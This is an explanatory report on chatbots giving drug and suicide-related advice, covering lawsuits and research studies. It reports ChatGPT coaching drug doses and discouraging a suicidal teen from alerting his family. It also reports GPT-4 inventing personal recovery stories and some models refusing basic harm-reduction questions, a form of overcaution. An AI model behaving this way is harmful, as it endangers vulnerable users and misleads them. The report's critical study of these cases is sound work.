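The chat logs of Sam Nelson, a Californian student who died of an overdose in May 2025 aged 19, contain examples of both. In November 2023 he asked ChatGPT how much of a widely sold herbal drug would get him high, explaining that he had found little information online and didn't want to take too much by accident. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused and told him to see a health professional. He answered, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the tab. Within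 18 months, ChatGPT was helping him plan how to take drugs.

Harm reduction aims to make drug use less dangerous without requiring the person to stop. Examples include needle exchanges and handing out naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. An abstinence-only reply tells the user not to take the drug and perhaps where to find treatment. That is often good advice, but it doesn't help someone who takes the drug anyway. A harm reduction reply can also say that not using is safest, and then explain how to recognise an overdose and when to call an ambulance.

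A chatbot can wrongly treat helping someone get higher as harm reduction. When Nelson wrote that he might take a much larger amount of one drug next time, ChatGPT praised his "good harm reduction instincts".

There is less research on chatbots and drug use than on depression, self-harm or eating disorders. Most of it concerns opioids and tests models from 2025 or earlier. Three of the main studies share three authors and use posts from Reddit's opioid communities.

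### How many people ask

In *Use of Generative AI for Substance-Related Information Among Young Adults*, Triguero Roura and Mauro (2026) surveyed 995 Americans aged 18 to 29 through Prolific in April 2026. They found that 32.3 per cent had used generative AI for information about alcohol or other drugs. Roughly 16 per cent of the whole sample did so at least monthly, and 1 per cent daily or almost daily.

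Most people who had asked AI about drugs seem to have been interested in safety. Of these users, 93 per cent wanted to know about consequences such as risks, 49 per cent wanted details about a substance, which could include dosage, and 35 per cent asked about addiction and related topics. They rated AI slightly less helpful on drugs than in general (4.12 against 4.44 out of 5) but slightly more trustworthy (3.66 against 3.51).

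Nearly all of them (93 per cent) had also searched Google for such information, so people may go back to a search engine if a chatbot refuses to answer. The effect on their safety depends on what they find there.

Like other online panels, this one may over-represent heavy AI users. The 32.3 per cent could also include people who asked because they were writing an essay or were worried about a friend. It is not an estimate of how many people who use drugs consult a chatbot about their own use.

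### Answers for people who are still using

Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, tested how chatbots answer people who inject drugs and haven't asked for help stopping. In July 2025, the Australian team asked four models 12 questions about equipment that lowers the risk of infection and where to find local services. Each correct piece of information earned points, up to a total of 60.

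Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87 per cent and ChatGPT-4o scored 77 per cent. Meta's Llama 4 scored 18 per cent, and a version of DeepSeek R1 built on an older Llama model scored 22 per cent. These two models refused to answer the most basic question about the equipment.

A wrong warning can be worse than a refusal. The DeepSeek model wrote that using the protective equipment was "highly discouraged due to significant health risks", but the equipment reduces those risks. Someone who believed the warning might well keep injecting without the equipment. ChatGPT-4o also gave one piece of harmful practical advice, despite its high score.

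The chatbots differed just as much in the help they suggested. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini gave contact details for services in two regional towns. Llama suggested services in Melbourne, and DeepSeek cited an American health agency.

The researchers worded their questions clearly, asked no follow-up questions, and knew which model had written each reply when they scored it. Companies have since released several newer models. The test is better evidence that chatbots can fail in both directions than of how any current chatbot would perform.

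Developers might reduce errors by making a chatbot answer from vetted documents. *Agentic AI for Substance Use Education* (Haghani, Kolagar and Atiquzzaman, 2026) describes a system that draws on 102 documents from the US Drug Enforcement Administration and searches the medical literature. Raters scored 90 of its replies on accuracy and three other criteria, and the averages ranged from 4.18 to 4.35 out of 5. The team has not yet tested it with the public. Its documents are mainly about education and prevention, so the ratings are weak evidence of how well it would serve someone who is still using drugs.

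### Answers for people in recovery

People recovering from opioid addiction often need advice that depends on their own history. Doctors commonly treat opioid use disorder with methadone or buprenorphine, opioids that control withdrawal and cravings. Some patients want to taper off these medicines by lowering the dose in steps. This can be dangerous because people who stop treatment may relapse after losing their tolerance, and an amount of opioids they once survived can then kill them.

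In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 answer 17,341 posts from five Reddit communities where people discuss recovery. Another model checked the replies against the communities' written and unwritten rules. About 35 per cent of the replies broke the rule against prescriptive guidance. That rule covers doses and tapering schedules, but also bossy statements such as telling someone they should be in therapy, so the share of replies with a dose or schedule was presumably lower.

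Three of the researchers, who had clinical expertise in substance use, also read 50 of the exchanges closely. In one, a person mentioned that they were considering tapering off their medication. GPT-4 wrote out a detailed plan without asking what they were taking, how treatment had gone so far or what they wanted. In another, it told someone who wished to stop their medication that the feeling was "completely valid", and did not mention the risks. It also recommended medication to a person who had asked about recovering without it. (A lawsuit reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* alleges a similar failure with a different kind of drug, claiming that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering anti-seizure medication.)

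Around 30 per cent of the replies included invented accounts of GPT-4's own experience of drugs or recovery, including one of having been through the process of quitting. Such accounts may be less common in ordinary chats, because these replies were for a forum where members often share their own stories. The study used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may do better on all of these points.

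The Reddit communities count specific instructions as a fault, whereas Choo's team awarded points for them. Both standards can be reasonable, depending on what the user asks. The signs of an overdose are much the same whoever asks, so a chatbot can explain them without knowing anything about the user. A tapering plan depends on what someone takes, how long they have taken it, and what happened the last time they tried to stop. A chatbot that doesn't know these things should ask, or leave the plan to a doctor who does.

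### Whether the answer should depend on who asks

In *Who's Asking?*, Kaur, Ayad and colleagues (2025) examined whether chatbots adjust their answers to the person asking. They took 5,107 questions from a Reddit opioid recovery community and had a Claude model write three versions of each, as a patient, a caregiver and a practitioner might ask it. The wording usually implied the role without stating it. They then put the 15,321 rewritten questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

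Replies to patients and caregivers were about 17 per cent more supportive than replies to practitioners, but contained about 19 per cent less knowledge. Adding a practitioner's perspective to a neutral question did not significantly change how much knowledge the reply contained, so the gap arose because patients and caregivers got less knowledge than a neutral question would elicit.

Some of this adjustment is sensible. A mother watching her son go through withdrawal may need plainer language and more reassurance than a nurse would. But she has at least as much need to know when withdrawal becomes dangerous, since she may be the only other person in the house. The scores measure how much information a reply contained, so they can't show whether the models left out anything important. Missing safety information would be more worrying than missing information about how a drug acts on the brain.

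### An experiment on stigma

*Exposure to Content Written by Large Language Models Can Reduce Stigma* (Mittal, Shah and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of benefit. Stigma deters people from treatment for opioid use disorder, and some of it is aimed at the medicines, which critics dismiss as swapping one drug for another. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read model-written replies to Reddit posts about the disorder, human-written replies to the same posts, or nothing. In one experiment, 2,141 people took part once, and in another, 107 took part daily for 14 days.

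The table shows the average change in attitudes on a scale from 1 to 5. A positive number means less stigma.

| Attitude towards | Time spent | Model-written replies | Human-written replies | Nothing to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication for opioid addiction | Once | +0.248 | +0.008 | +0.113 |
| Medication for opioid addiction | 14 days | +0.435 | +0.048 | +0.092 |
| People with the disorder | Once | +0.058 | −0.112 | +0.022 |
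| People with the disorder | 14 days | −0.247 | −0.303 | −0.419 |
| The disorder itself | Once | −0.229 | −0.437 | −0.164 |
| The disorder itself | 14 days | +0.193 | +0.058 | −0.022 |

The result for medication is convincing because the model-written replies did significantly better than both alternatives in both experiments. However, the effect of a single reading was small, at 0.135 points more than reading nothing. The model-written replies were not significantly better than nothing at improving attitudes towards people with the disorder in either experiment. After a single reading, people had significantly worse attitudes towards the disorder itself, which include whether they think full recovery is possible, than people who read nothing.

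Participants who began with very favourable attitudes tended to become less favourable after reading the model's replies, and those who began with unfavourable attitudes tended to become more favourable. The researchers take this as a sign that the replies can harm people who already hold favourable views. But people with extreme scores usually score closer to the average when they answer again, whatever they have read in between, so the replies may not have caused this pattern.

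The experiment measured readers' opinions, so it can't show whether anyone with an opioid problem started or stayed in treatment. No participant talked with a chatbot. Participants rated the model-written replies as significantly more credible than the human-written ones. That credibility is useful when a reply is accurate, but it would be dangerous in replies like GPT-4's tapering plan.

### The death of Sam Nelson

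SFGATE based its account of Nelson's case on 18 months of chat logs that his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave its reporters. He was studying psychology at the University of California, Merced, and was using drugs heavily to cope with anxiety and depression. He also asked ChatGPT about homework and computer problems. Over time, it began giving him specific doses, encouraging him and suggesting playlists to suit the drug he was taking. PBS reports that in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test with supposed 13-year-olds, ChatGPT volunteered follow-up information nearly half the time, and that information also included playlists for a drug-fuelled party.

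Two weeks before Nelson died, a friend used his account to tell ChatGPT that Nelson had taken an enormous overdose. ChatGPT correctly called it a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. Over the next ten hours, its answers to further questions shifted from warnings towards advice on getting a stronger effect. Nelson then described a worrying symptom and asked it to leave out the dangers, saying "I don't want to worry". ChatGPT named a possible serious cause but told him the symptom was probably temporary. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist, told SFGATE that he would have refused to answer without discussing the dangers.

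On his last night, Nelson asked whether one drug would relieve the nausea caused by another. ChatGPT warned him that taking them together was dangerous, but then suggested an amount, provided he had not taken other depressants such as alcohol. He had been drinking, and the toxicology report attributed his death to alcohol and the two drugs, which probably stopped his breathing. As with GPT-4's tapering plan, the chatbot could have asked about the crucial fact, in this case whether he had been drinking. The day before, his mother had taken him to a clinic, where he got a number to call for a psychiatric appointment.

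His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 12 May 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), they allege defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, and claim that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence. They want damages and a court order pausing OpenAI's health products.

Accounts of ChatGPT's warnings differ. In Tech Justice Law's press release, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, one of the family's lawyers says that ChatGPT did not give "even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal". The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that Turner-Scott told Congress ChatGPT had assured her son the combination was safe. According to Gizmodo, the complaint accepts that ChatGPT warned him such mixtures could be dangerous, but alleges that it never advised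 him to seek urgent medical attention. SFGATE also concluded from his drinking that he had not followed ChatGPT's advice, whereas the lawyers say that he died after following it.

It is also unclear why ChatGPT went from refusing to coaching. The complaint attributes the change to the switch to GPT-4o in 2024. SFGATE points to OpenAI's admission that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and to ChatGPT's memory of Nelson's earlier chats, which was full by the time he died. Nelson also pressed for answers when ChatGPT withheld them. All of these factors may have contributed, and one user's logs aren't enough to separate their effects.

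OpenAI called the death "heartbreaking". In response to the lawsuit, it said that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and that the company has since strengthened ChatGPT's responses in sensitive situations. But withdrawing one model doesn't necessarily remove the weakness. The chatbots in *SAFE-Teen*, some of them much newer, were also more likely to help with substance misuse when a simulated teenager pushed back.

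## Deaths, lawsuits and reports of harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from southern California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, before Sam Nelson's parents did, and his case has the fullest public record.

Most of what the public knows about these deaths comes from legal complaints, which set out what plaintiffs hope to prove. Neither a complaint nor the company's reply is a neutral account. A complaint can quote messages accurately but leave out others that would change their meaning, and its explanation of a death is an allegation until a court decides.

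### Adam Raine

Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for homework. Tuquero (2025) reports for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that he asked about geometry, chemistry, history and university admissions before he started to confide in it. According to the family's *First Amended Complaint*, by late autumn he had told ChatGPT that when his anxiety was bad, he found it "calming" to know that he could kill himself. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) recounts the allegation that he began asking about methods in December and that ChatGPT supplied details. By March, his family says, he was using ChatGPT for around four hours a day.

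That month he wrote that ChatGPT was his only friend, except perhaps his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", but that it had seen everything and was still there. After a suicide attempt, he told ChatGPT that he had tried to get his mother to notice an injury and that she had said nothing, and it answered, "You're not invisible to me."

Days later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." Here the chatbot discouraged a boy from trying to get his family to intervene, whereas in most of the failures described so far, a chatbot left out a referral or gave information it shouldn't have.

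On 6 April he wrote that he didn't want his parents to blame themselves. ChatGPT replied that this did not mean he owed them survival, and offered to help him write a suicide note. Concern for their families keeps many suicidal people alive, so the response undercut one of his reasons for living. The family's lawyers also say that ChatGPT gave him practical instructions on the night he died.

The complaint cites counts from OpenAI's own systems, in which Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. The difference is less informative than it seems, because ChatGPT's replies tend to be much longer than the messages they answer (the one about his brother was 384 words). The count also includes referrals as well as encouragement, since the American crisis line has "suicide" in its name.

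OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages as self-harm content. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* reports that 181 of these scored above 50 per cent confidence and 23 above 90 per cent. Some of the low-scoring flags could be false alarms, but 23 high-scoring ones from a single user are hard to dismiss. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were and did not end them. If so, the main failure came after detection, as it often did in the tests of single replies.

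### The claim that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards

In October 2025 the family amended its complaint to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference (Ostrovsky, 2025, *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*). The change could raise the damages, but the family would have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

The claim rests largely on OpenAI's written guidelines for its models. In July 2022 these required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm. Under the version from May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" but must not encourage or enable self-harm. In February 2025 OpenAI introduced a list of disallowed content that did not include self-harm, but it kept the instruction not to encourage or enable self-harm elsewhere in the guidelines.

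Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, calls the May 2024 rules contradictory. They aren't contradictory in principle, since crisis counsellors keep people talking without encouraging them to die. A flat refusal may not be safer, since the stock refusals in the tests offered little help. But a rule that suits a trained counsellor may be a bad one for a model that tends to agree with people, and OpenAI could have tested this before release. Edelson says OpenAI cut months of safety testing to a week in order to beat Google. The lawyers also expect to submit evidence that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release, according to Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025).

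According to the amended complaint, Raine's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to a few hundred a day in April, after the February change, and the share about self-harm rose tenfold. The change in ChatGPT's behaviour could have caused this, but so could worsening illness, and he had already been asking about methods in December. His chats are even weaker evidence about the May 2024 change, because he began using ChatGPT regularly four months after it.

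### OpenAI's answer

In its response, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chats shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). According to the filing, Raine told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors for several years before he used it. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he broke its terms, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

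The terms of use may affect who is liable, but not how the replies affected him. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely both that he would have died anyway and that a bad reply would do serious damage. A California jury would normally ask whether the product was a substantial factor in the death, which doesn't require it to be the only factor.

The 100 referrals are weaker evidence because their timing is not public. Most may have come in the early months, before the safeguards could weaken in the way OpenAI has acknowledged they can in long conversations, or they may have continued until the end. Both sides may be quoting real messages, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline one day and advise against alerting the family the next.

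OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the complaint used selected portions of the chats that need more context. The company submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, so the public could not read them. In a December update, it said the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. J. Eli Wade-Scott, another of the family's lawyers, told Tuquero that it was disingenuous for OpenAI to shift liability, because ChatGPT was the last thing Raine talked to.

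### The later lawsuits

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, which both specialise in suing technology companies, brought seven more cases. Four concern the suicides of Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joe Ceccanti (48) and Joshua Enneking (26 or 32; the lawyers give both ages). The plaintiffs in the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, say that ChatGPT made them delusional.

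The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) granted a petition to bring these seven cases before a single judge, along with the Raine case and four others. The petition's lawyers blame the same features of GPT-4o in all eight original cases, including its memory for intimate details, humanlike manner, sycophancy and constant availability. They also describe the injuries in nearly identical words, attributing "AI-related delusional disorder" to everyone, including Raine. But the messages quoted from his case show despair and isolation, not delusions. The phrase is a lawyer's summary and should not be read as a diagnosis.

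The four November suits over deaths also allege that OpenAI violated a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. That claim depends largely on the exact wording of ChatGPT's replies and on whether a company can "deliberately" encourage anything through a model's output.

In June 2026 a Canadian mother, Kristie Carrier, sued OpenAI over the death of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, summarises the allegations. Alice first used ChatGPT in 2023 to fix computer problems, and the next year began asking it about suicidal thoughts. It initially sent her to crisis lines. Later, it allegedly agreed with her that they didn't help, and criticised her partner. According to the complaint, she disclosed suicidal thoughts more than a dozen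 times, and OpenAI's systems never passed the conversations to a human reviewer.

If the account is accurate, the exchange resembles the scripted conversations run by Nepal's team, in which many chatbots dropped a referral once the user had refused it, but ChatGPT also agreed that helplines are useless. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that the version of ChatGPT Alice used is no longer available. Her mother wants the court to make OpenAI end conversations about self-harm automatically, which would protect some users but cut others off while they are asking for help.

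A month later, a man with bipolar disorder sued, alleging that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October. One is on behalf of Mathias Habib, who died at 15 with no history of mental health problems. According to the complaint, ChatGPT steered his chats towards philosophy without his asking, and within three months he came to see life as suffering and death as freedom. The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis, from which they are recovering. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists a fourth suit, filed the same day by James Gates.

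OpenAI pointed to a history of risk factors in Raine's case but could not easily do so in Habib's. According to the press release, a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. But many people who die by suicide have no known mental health condition, and failing to find another cause doesn't show that ChatGPT was the cause. So far, only the plaintiffs' side of this case is public.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida was the first, in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October. Their complaints cite suicides among many other harms, but the main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A court could decide whether those claims were misleading without deciding what caused any particular death.

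### What the courts have decided

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have set a trial date or ruled on whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths. The rulings so far concern whether and where the cases can go ahead. In February 2026, the San Francisco court coordinated the 12 cases and paused them until a new judge took over. OpenAI had supported coordination, and the Raines had opposed it. By June, the proceeding included 18 suits over suicides and suicide attempts, according to Carrier's lawyers.

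A federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling lets the family try to prove its claims but does not decide whether they are true.

In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued the maker of the companion chatbot Character.AI in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers a chatbot's output. This ruling makes it easier for families to have their claims against OpenAI heard, although another court need not agree.

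### The 185 reports

Most people who believe that a chatbot harmed them never sue. The Human Line Project, the support group that helped Moore's team find its chat logs, collects their accounts through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the accounts the group received between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and reports with too little detail, the team at King's College London had 185. Of these, 95 were about the person writing and 90 were about someone else, usually a relative or partner.

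Two raters with clinical experience read each report, and a third settled disagreements. They judged that 102 of the 185 reports (55 per cent) described delusional beliefs. Eleven mentioned suicidal thoughts, three a suicide attempt and four a death by suicide.

| What the report described | About themselves (95) | About someone else (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional beliefs | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Social isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
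| Chatbot validated the person's beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| Depression | 10.5% | 2.2% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 7.4% | 4.4% |
| Suicide attempt | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Death by suicide | Not applicable | 4.4% |

The two groups evidently noticed different things. Families see someone withdraw but may never read the chats, which would explain why only one of the 90 reported that the chatbot encouraged harm. People who have a delusion may not recognise it as one. The team also suggests that relatives may report the more severe or noticeable cases.

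The raters agreed perfectly on which reports described a suicide, but only moderately on which described delusions (kappa 0.52) and on whether the chatbot had encouraged harm (0.44). Many accounts were too short to show how firmly someone held a belief. No one checked the reports against medical records or transcripts.

People chose to send these reports to a group known for its work on AI and delusions, so the 55 per cent figure for delusions describes only those who contacted the group, not all harmed users. The low numbers for depression and suicidal thoughts are just as hard to interpret, because people may have had symptoms that the reports didn't mention. Among those writing about themselves, 55 per cent had a previous psychiatric diagnosis. The form for relatives didn't include a question about this, so the overall figure of 32 per cent is probably too low.

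ChatGPT featured in 126 of the reports, Gemini in eight and Claude in seven. The team notes that the differences may simply reflect how many people use each chatbot. The team has ties to both sides of the dispute, since the head of the Human Line Project is an author of the study and two of the King's researchers have funding from OpenAI for other work.

Of the 86 reports that gave a month for when the harm began, most fell between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and it introduced cross-chat memory the same month. The timing of the reports may reflect these changes, but ChatGPT's audience was also growing quickly, and the form opened in August, when people would have remembered recent troubles best. The researchers treat the reports as an early warning to investigate and do not claim that they show chatbots caused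 the harm.

### Why counting cases can't settle the matter

The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users died at that rate, and ChatGPT had no effect on any of them, the expected number of suicides among them would be:

1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000 a year

That is nearly 300 a day. The true figure could be well above or below this, because suicide rates vary greatly by country, age and sex, and ChatGPT's users are not representative of the world's population. A rate of 6 per 100,000 would mean 72,000 suicides a year, and a rate of 12 would mean 144,000. Each of these totals is thousands of times the number of deaths in the lawsuits.

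Altman gave a similar estimate in September 2025, that about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT and then kill themselves. At the world suicide rate, about that many deaths would be expected among the 800 million users ChatGPT had around then, so the estimate is little evidence of what their conversations contained. Ostrovsky reports that Altman presented ChatGPT as having failed to save these people, not as responsible for their deaths, but the estimate doesn't support either description.

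A few dozen lawsuits are compatible with ChatGPT either slightly raising or slightly lowering its users' risk of suicide. If it raised the risk by 1 per cent, there would be about 1,080 extra deaths a year, on top of the 108,000 that would have happened anyway. If it lowered the risk by 1 per cent, nearly 107,000 users would still die by suicide each year. In both cases, some bereaved parents would find months of ChatGPT conversations about suicide.

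Even a large number of shocking transcripts would leave the overall effect unknown. If one in 20 of the users who died had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, there would be 5,400 such records a year. If one in 100 of those contained encouragement, 54 families could find it, and each might have a strong case. But nobody would know how many other people had felt a little better after using ChatGPT, because they have no reason to sue.

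National suicide statistics are too coarse to show much about the effect of chatbots. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, American suicides rose by almost 5 per cent between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A chatbot effect of 1 per cent could easily go unnoticed among changes of that size.

The base rate is not a defence in any single case, just as a hospital can't answer a malpractice claim by pointing out that patients die every day. ChatGPT could also cause some deaths and prevent an equal number of others, which would leave the total unchanged despite the harm to those who died and their families.

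Case reports are more useful when the harm is rare without the suspected cause. Doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects from a fairly small number of cases because the defects were so unusual, whereas suicide is common and has many causes. The reports of delusions seem more like the thalidomide cases, since in 47 of the 102 cases the person believed that the AI was conscious. But people have long had delusions about the technology of their time, including radio and television. Someone who would have become psychotic anyway might well have had a delusion about ChatGPT if they were using it all day.

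### What transcripts can show

Full transcripts can settle some of the factual disputes in these lawsuits, such as whether ChatGPT or Mathias Habib first raised the idea that death is freedom, and when Adam Raine received his 100 referrals. OpenAI's internal records could show whether any of Alice Carrier's messages triggered a flag and what happened next. Transcripts also show whether the chatbot encouraged someone to get help or talked them out of it. This is the most useful thing to look for because it shows how a different reply could have changed what happened.

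The transcript can't show what would have happened otherwise. Raine's family might have found the sign he wanted to leave and got him help, or he might not have left it. He might have found the information about methods that ChatGPT gave him by searching the web. He may also have had a bad day at school or a conversation with a friend that he never mentioned. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asks people to reserve judgement because initial filings often leave out many circumstances. That is fair, but the same caution applies equally to the excerpts and totals that OpenAI has chosen to publicise.

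To go from single cases to an estimate of whether chatbots' encouragement of suicide contributes to deaths, researchers would also need transcripts from users who lived. In a case-control study, they would match each user who died with several living users of similar age and history who had written equally alarming messages, then compare the replies. If 10 per cent of those who died had received encouragement, compared with 5 per cent of the others, the odds of having received it would be about twice as high among those who died. Some of that difference could still arise because people closest to suicide press hardest for such replies, so the researchers would also have to compare what each person wrote just before the reply.

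Nobody outside the companies could do this study alone, because even coroners and health authorities rarely see the chats of people who died. OpenAI has the conversations but doesn't necessarily know which of its users have died.

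## Experiments on what chatbot use does to people

In experiments, researchers decide who talks to a chatbot, or which version they get, and then measure how people change. This can show whether chatbots worsen distress, which the surveys could not do because distressed people use chatbots more anyway.

Studies that follow people over time show what came first, but they can still mislead about cause. Someone whose marriage is failing may start confiding in a chatbot and become depressed two months later, but might have become just as depressed without it. If researchers assign people to groups at random, each group will have roughly equal numbers of people with failing marriages, and of people who differ in ways nobody thought to measure. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the cause is probably whatever the researchers assigned.

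Most trials of general-purpose chatbots compare two versions of a chatbot. Such trials can show that one version is worse than the other, but not whether either is worse than using no chatbot.

### Four weeks of daily conversations

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked American adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type, to speak with a chatbot that had a neutral voice or to speak with one that had a more expressive, engaging voice. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), non-personal topics or anything they chose.

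The table shows differences in points on each scale after four weeks. The last column gives the difference for each additional standard deviation of daily time spent talking to the chatbot. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk.

| Outcome | Engaging voice, compared with text | Personal topics, compared with free choice | Longer daily use (not randomised) |
|---|---|---|---|
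| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0 to 5) | +0.03 (not significant) | None reported | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The differences between the randomised groups are very small. Participants' loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start, so a change of 0.03 is about 4 per cent of the spread between people. The correlations with longer use look more worrying because they all point towards harm. The team adjusted for starting scores, but someone who became lonelier in the second week may then have talked to ChatGPT more.

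Even the randomised comparisons have weaknesses. The team adjusted them for daily use, but the assignment had changed how long people used the chatbot. People given the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people who typed. Adjusting for something the assignment affects can reintroduce the bias that random assignment removes. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study, and the kinds of people who dropped out may have differed between groups.

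On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the time of year, rather than the chatbot, could have caused these changes. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, whereas Adam Raine's family says he was spending about four hours a day on ChatGPT by the end of his life. Depression was not one of the four main outcomes.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether a chatbot's manner makes people attached to it. The researchers added a fixed pattern of numbers to the internal calculations of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which made the model warmer and more personal or cooler and more formal, depending on the pattern's strength and sign. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of five versions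 for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

Compared with the cooler versions, the warmer ones added 6.0 points to participants' sadness when conversations ended, 10.3 points to their feeling of being understood, and 2.7 points to their reliance on the chatbot, all on scales from 0 to 100. Reliance meant wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, or acting on its advice or information. Participants did not find the warmer versions more helpful. They found them more engaging, but this advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth.

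Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions. The median model released in 2025 scored 0.28 on the team's scale from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), so ordinary commercial chatbots were somewhat warm.

The team also randomly assigned people to discuss emotional matters or British politics. Emotional conversations increased reliance by 8.6 points, and the gap grew over the month. Part of this difference probably comes from how reliance was measured, since people who spend a month debating policy have fewer personal problems to bring back to the chatbot and less advice to act on.

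In a second trial, 1,506 people from the same pool had only one conversation during the month, making them close to a control group with no chatbot. Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks of regular use had no discernible benefit for psychological and social health. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot's design can increase attachment, but it does not show that the attachment made anyone depressed.

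### Taking a chatbot's advice

In July 2025, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. About 95 per cent returned two to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the hobby group. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62 per cent said they had. This could help or harm them, depending on the advice. People don't seem to follow advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted a chatbot's moral advice when the chatbot justified it badly.

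Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on well-being than those who had discussed a hobby (−0.09 on a score combining ten questionnaires). Luettgau and colleagues suggest that talking about a hobby gave people a brief lift, so the gap does not necessarily mean that the advice hurt anyone. At follow-up the gap had nearly closed (−0.02, 95 per cent interval −0.07 to 0.04).

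An average can hide a few people who got much worse, so the team also used the PHQ-2, the first two questions of the PHQ-9, to count the people who worsened. Roughly 6 to 8 per cent of people in each group worsened by a clinically meaningful amount or crossed the threshold for probable depression. The rates were similar whether people had talked about a problem or a hobby. Every group used a chatbot, so we can't tell how many people would have worsened without one.

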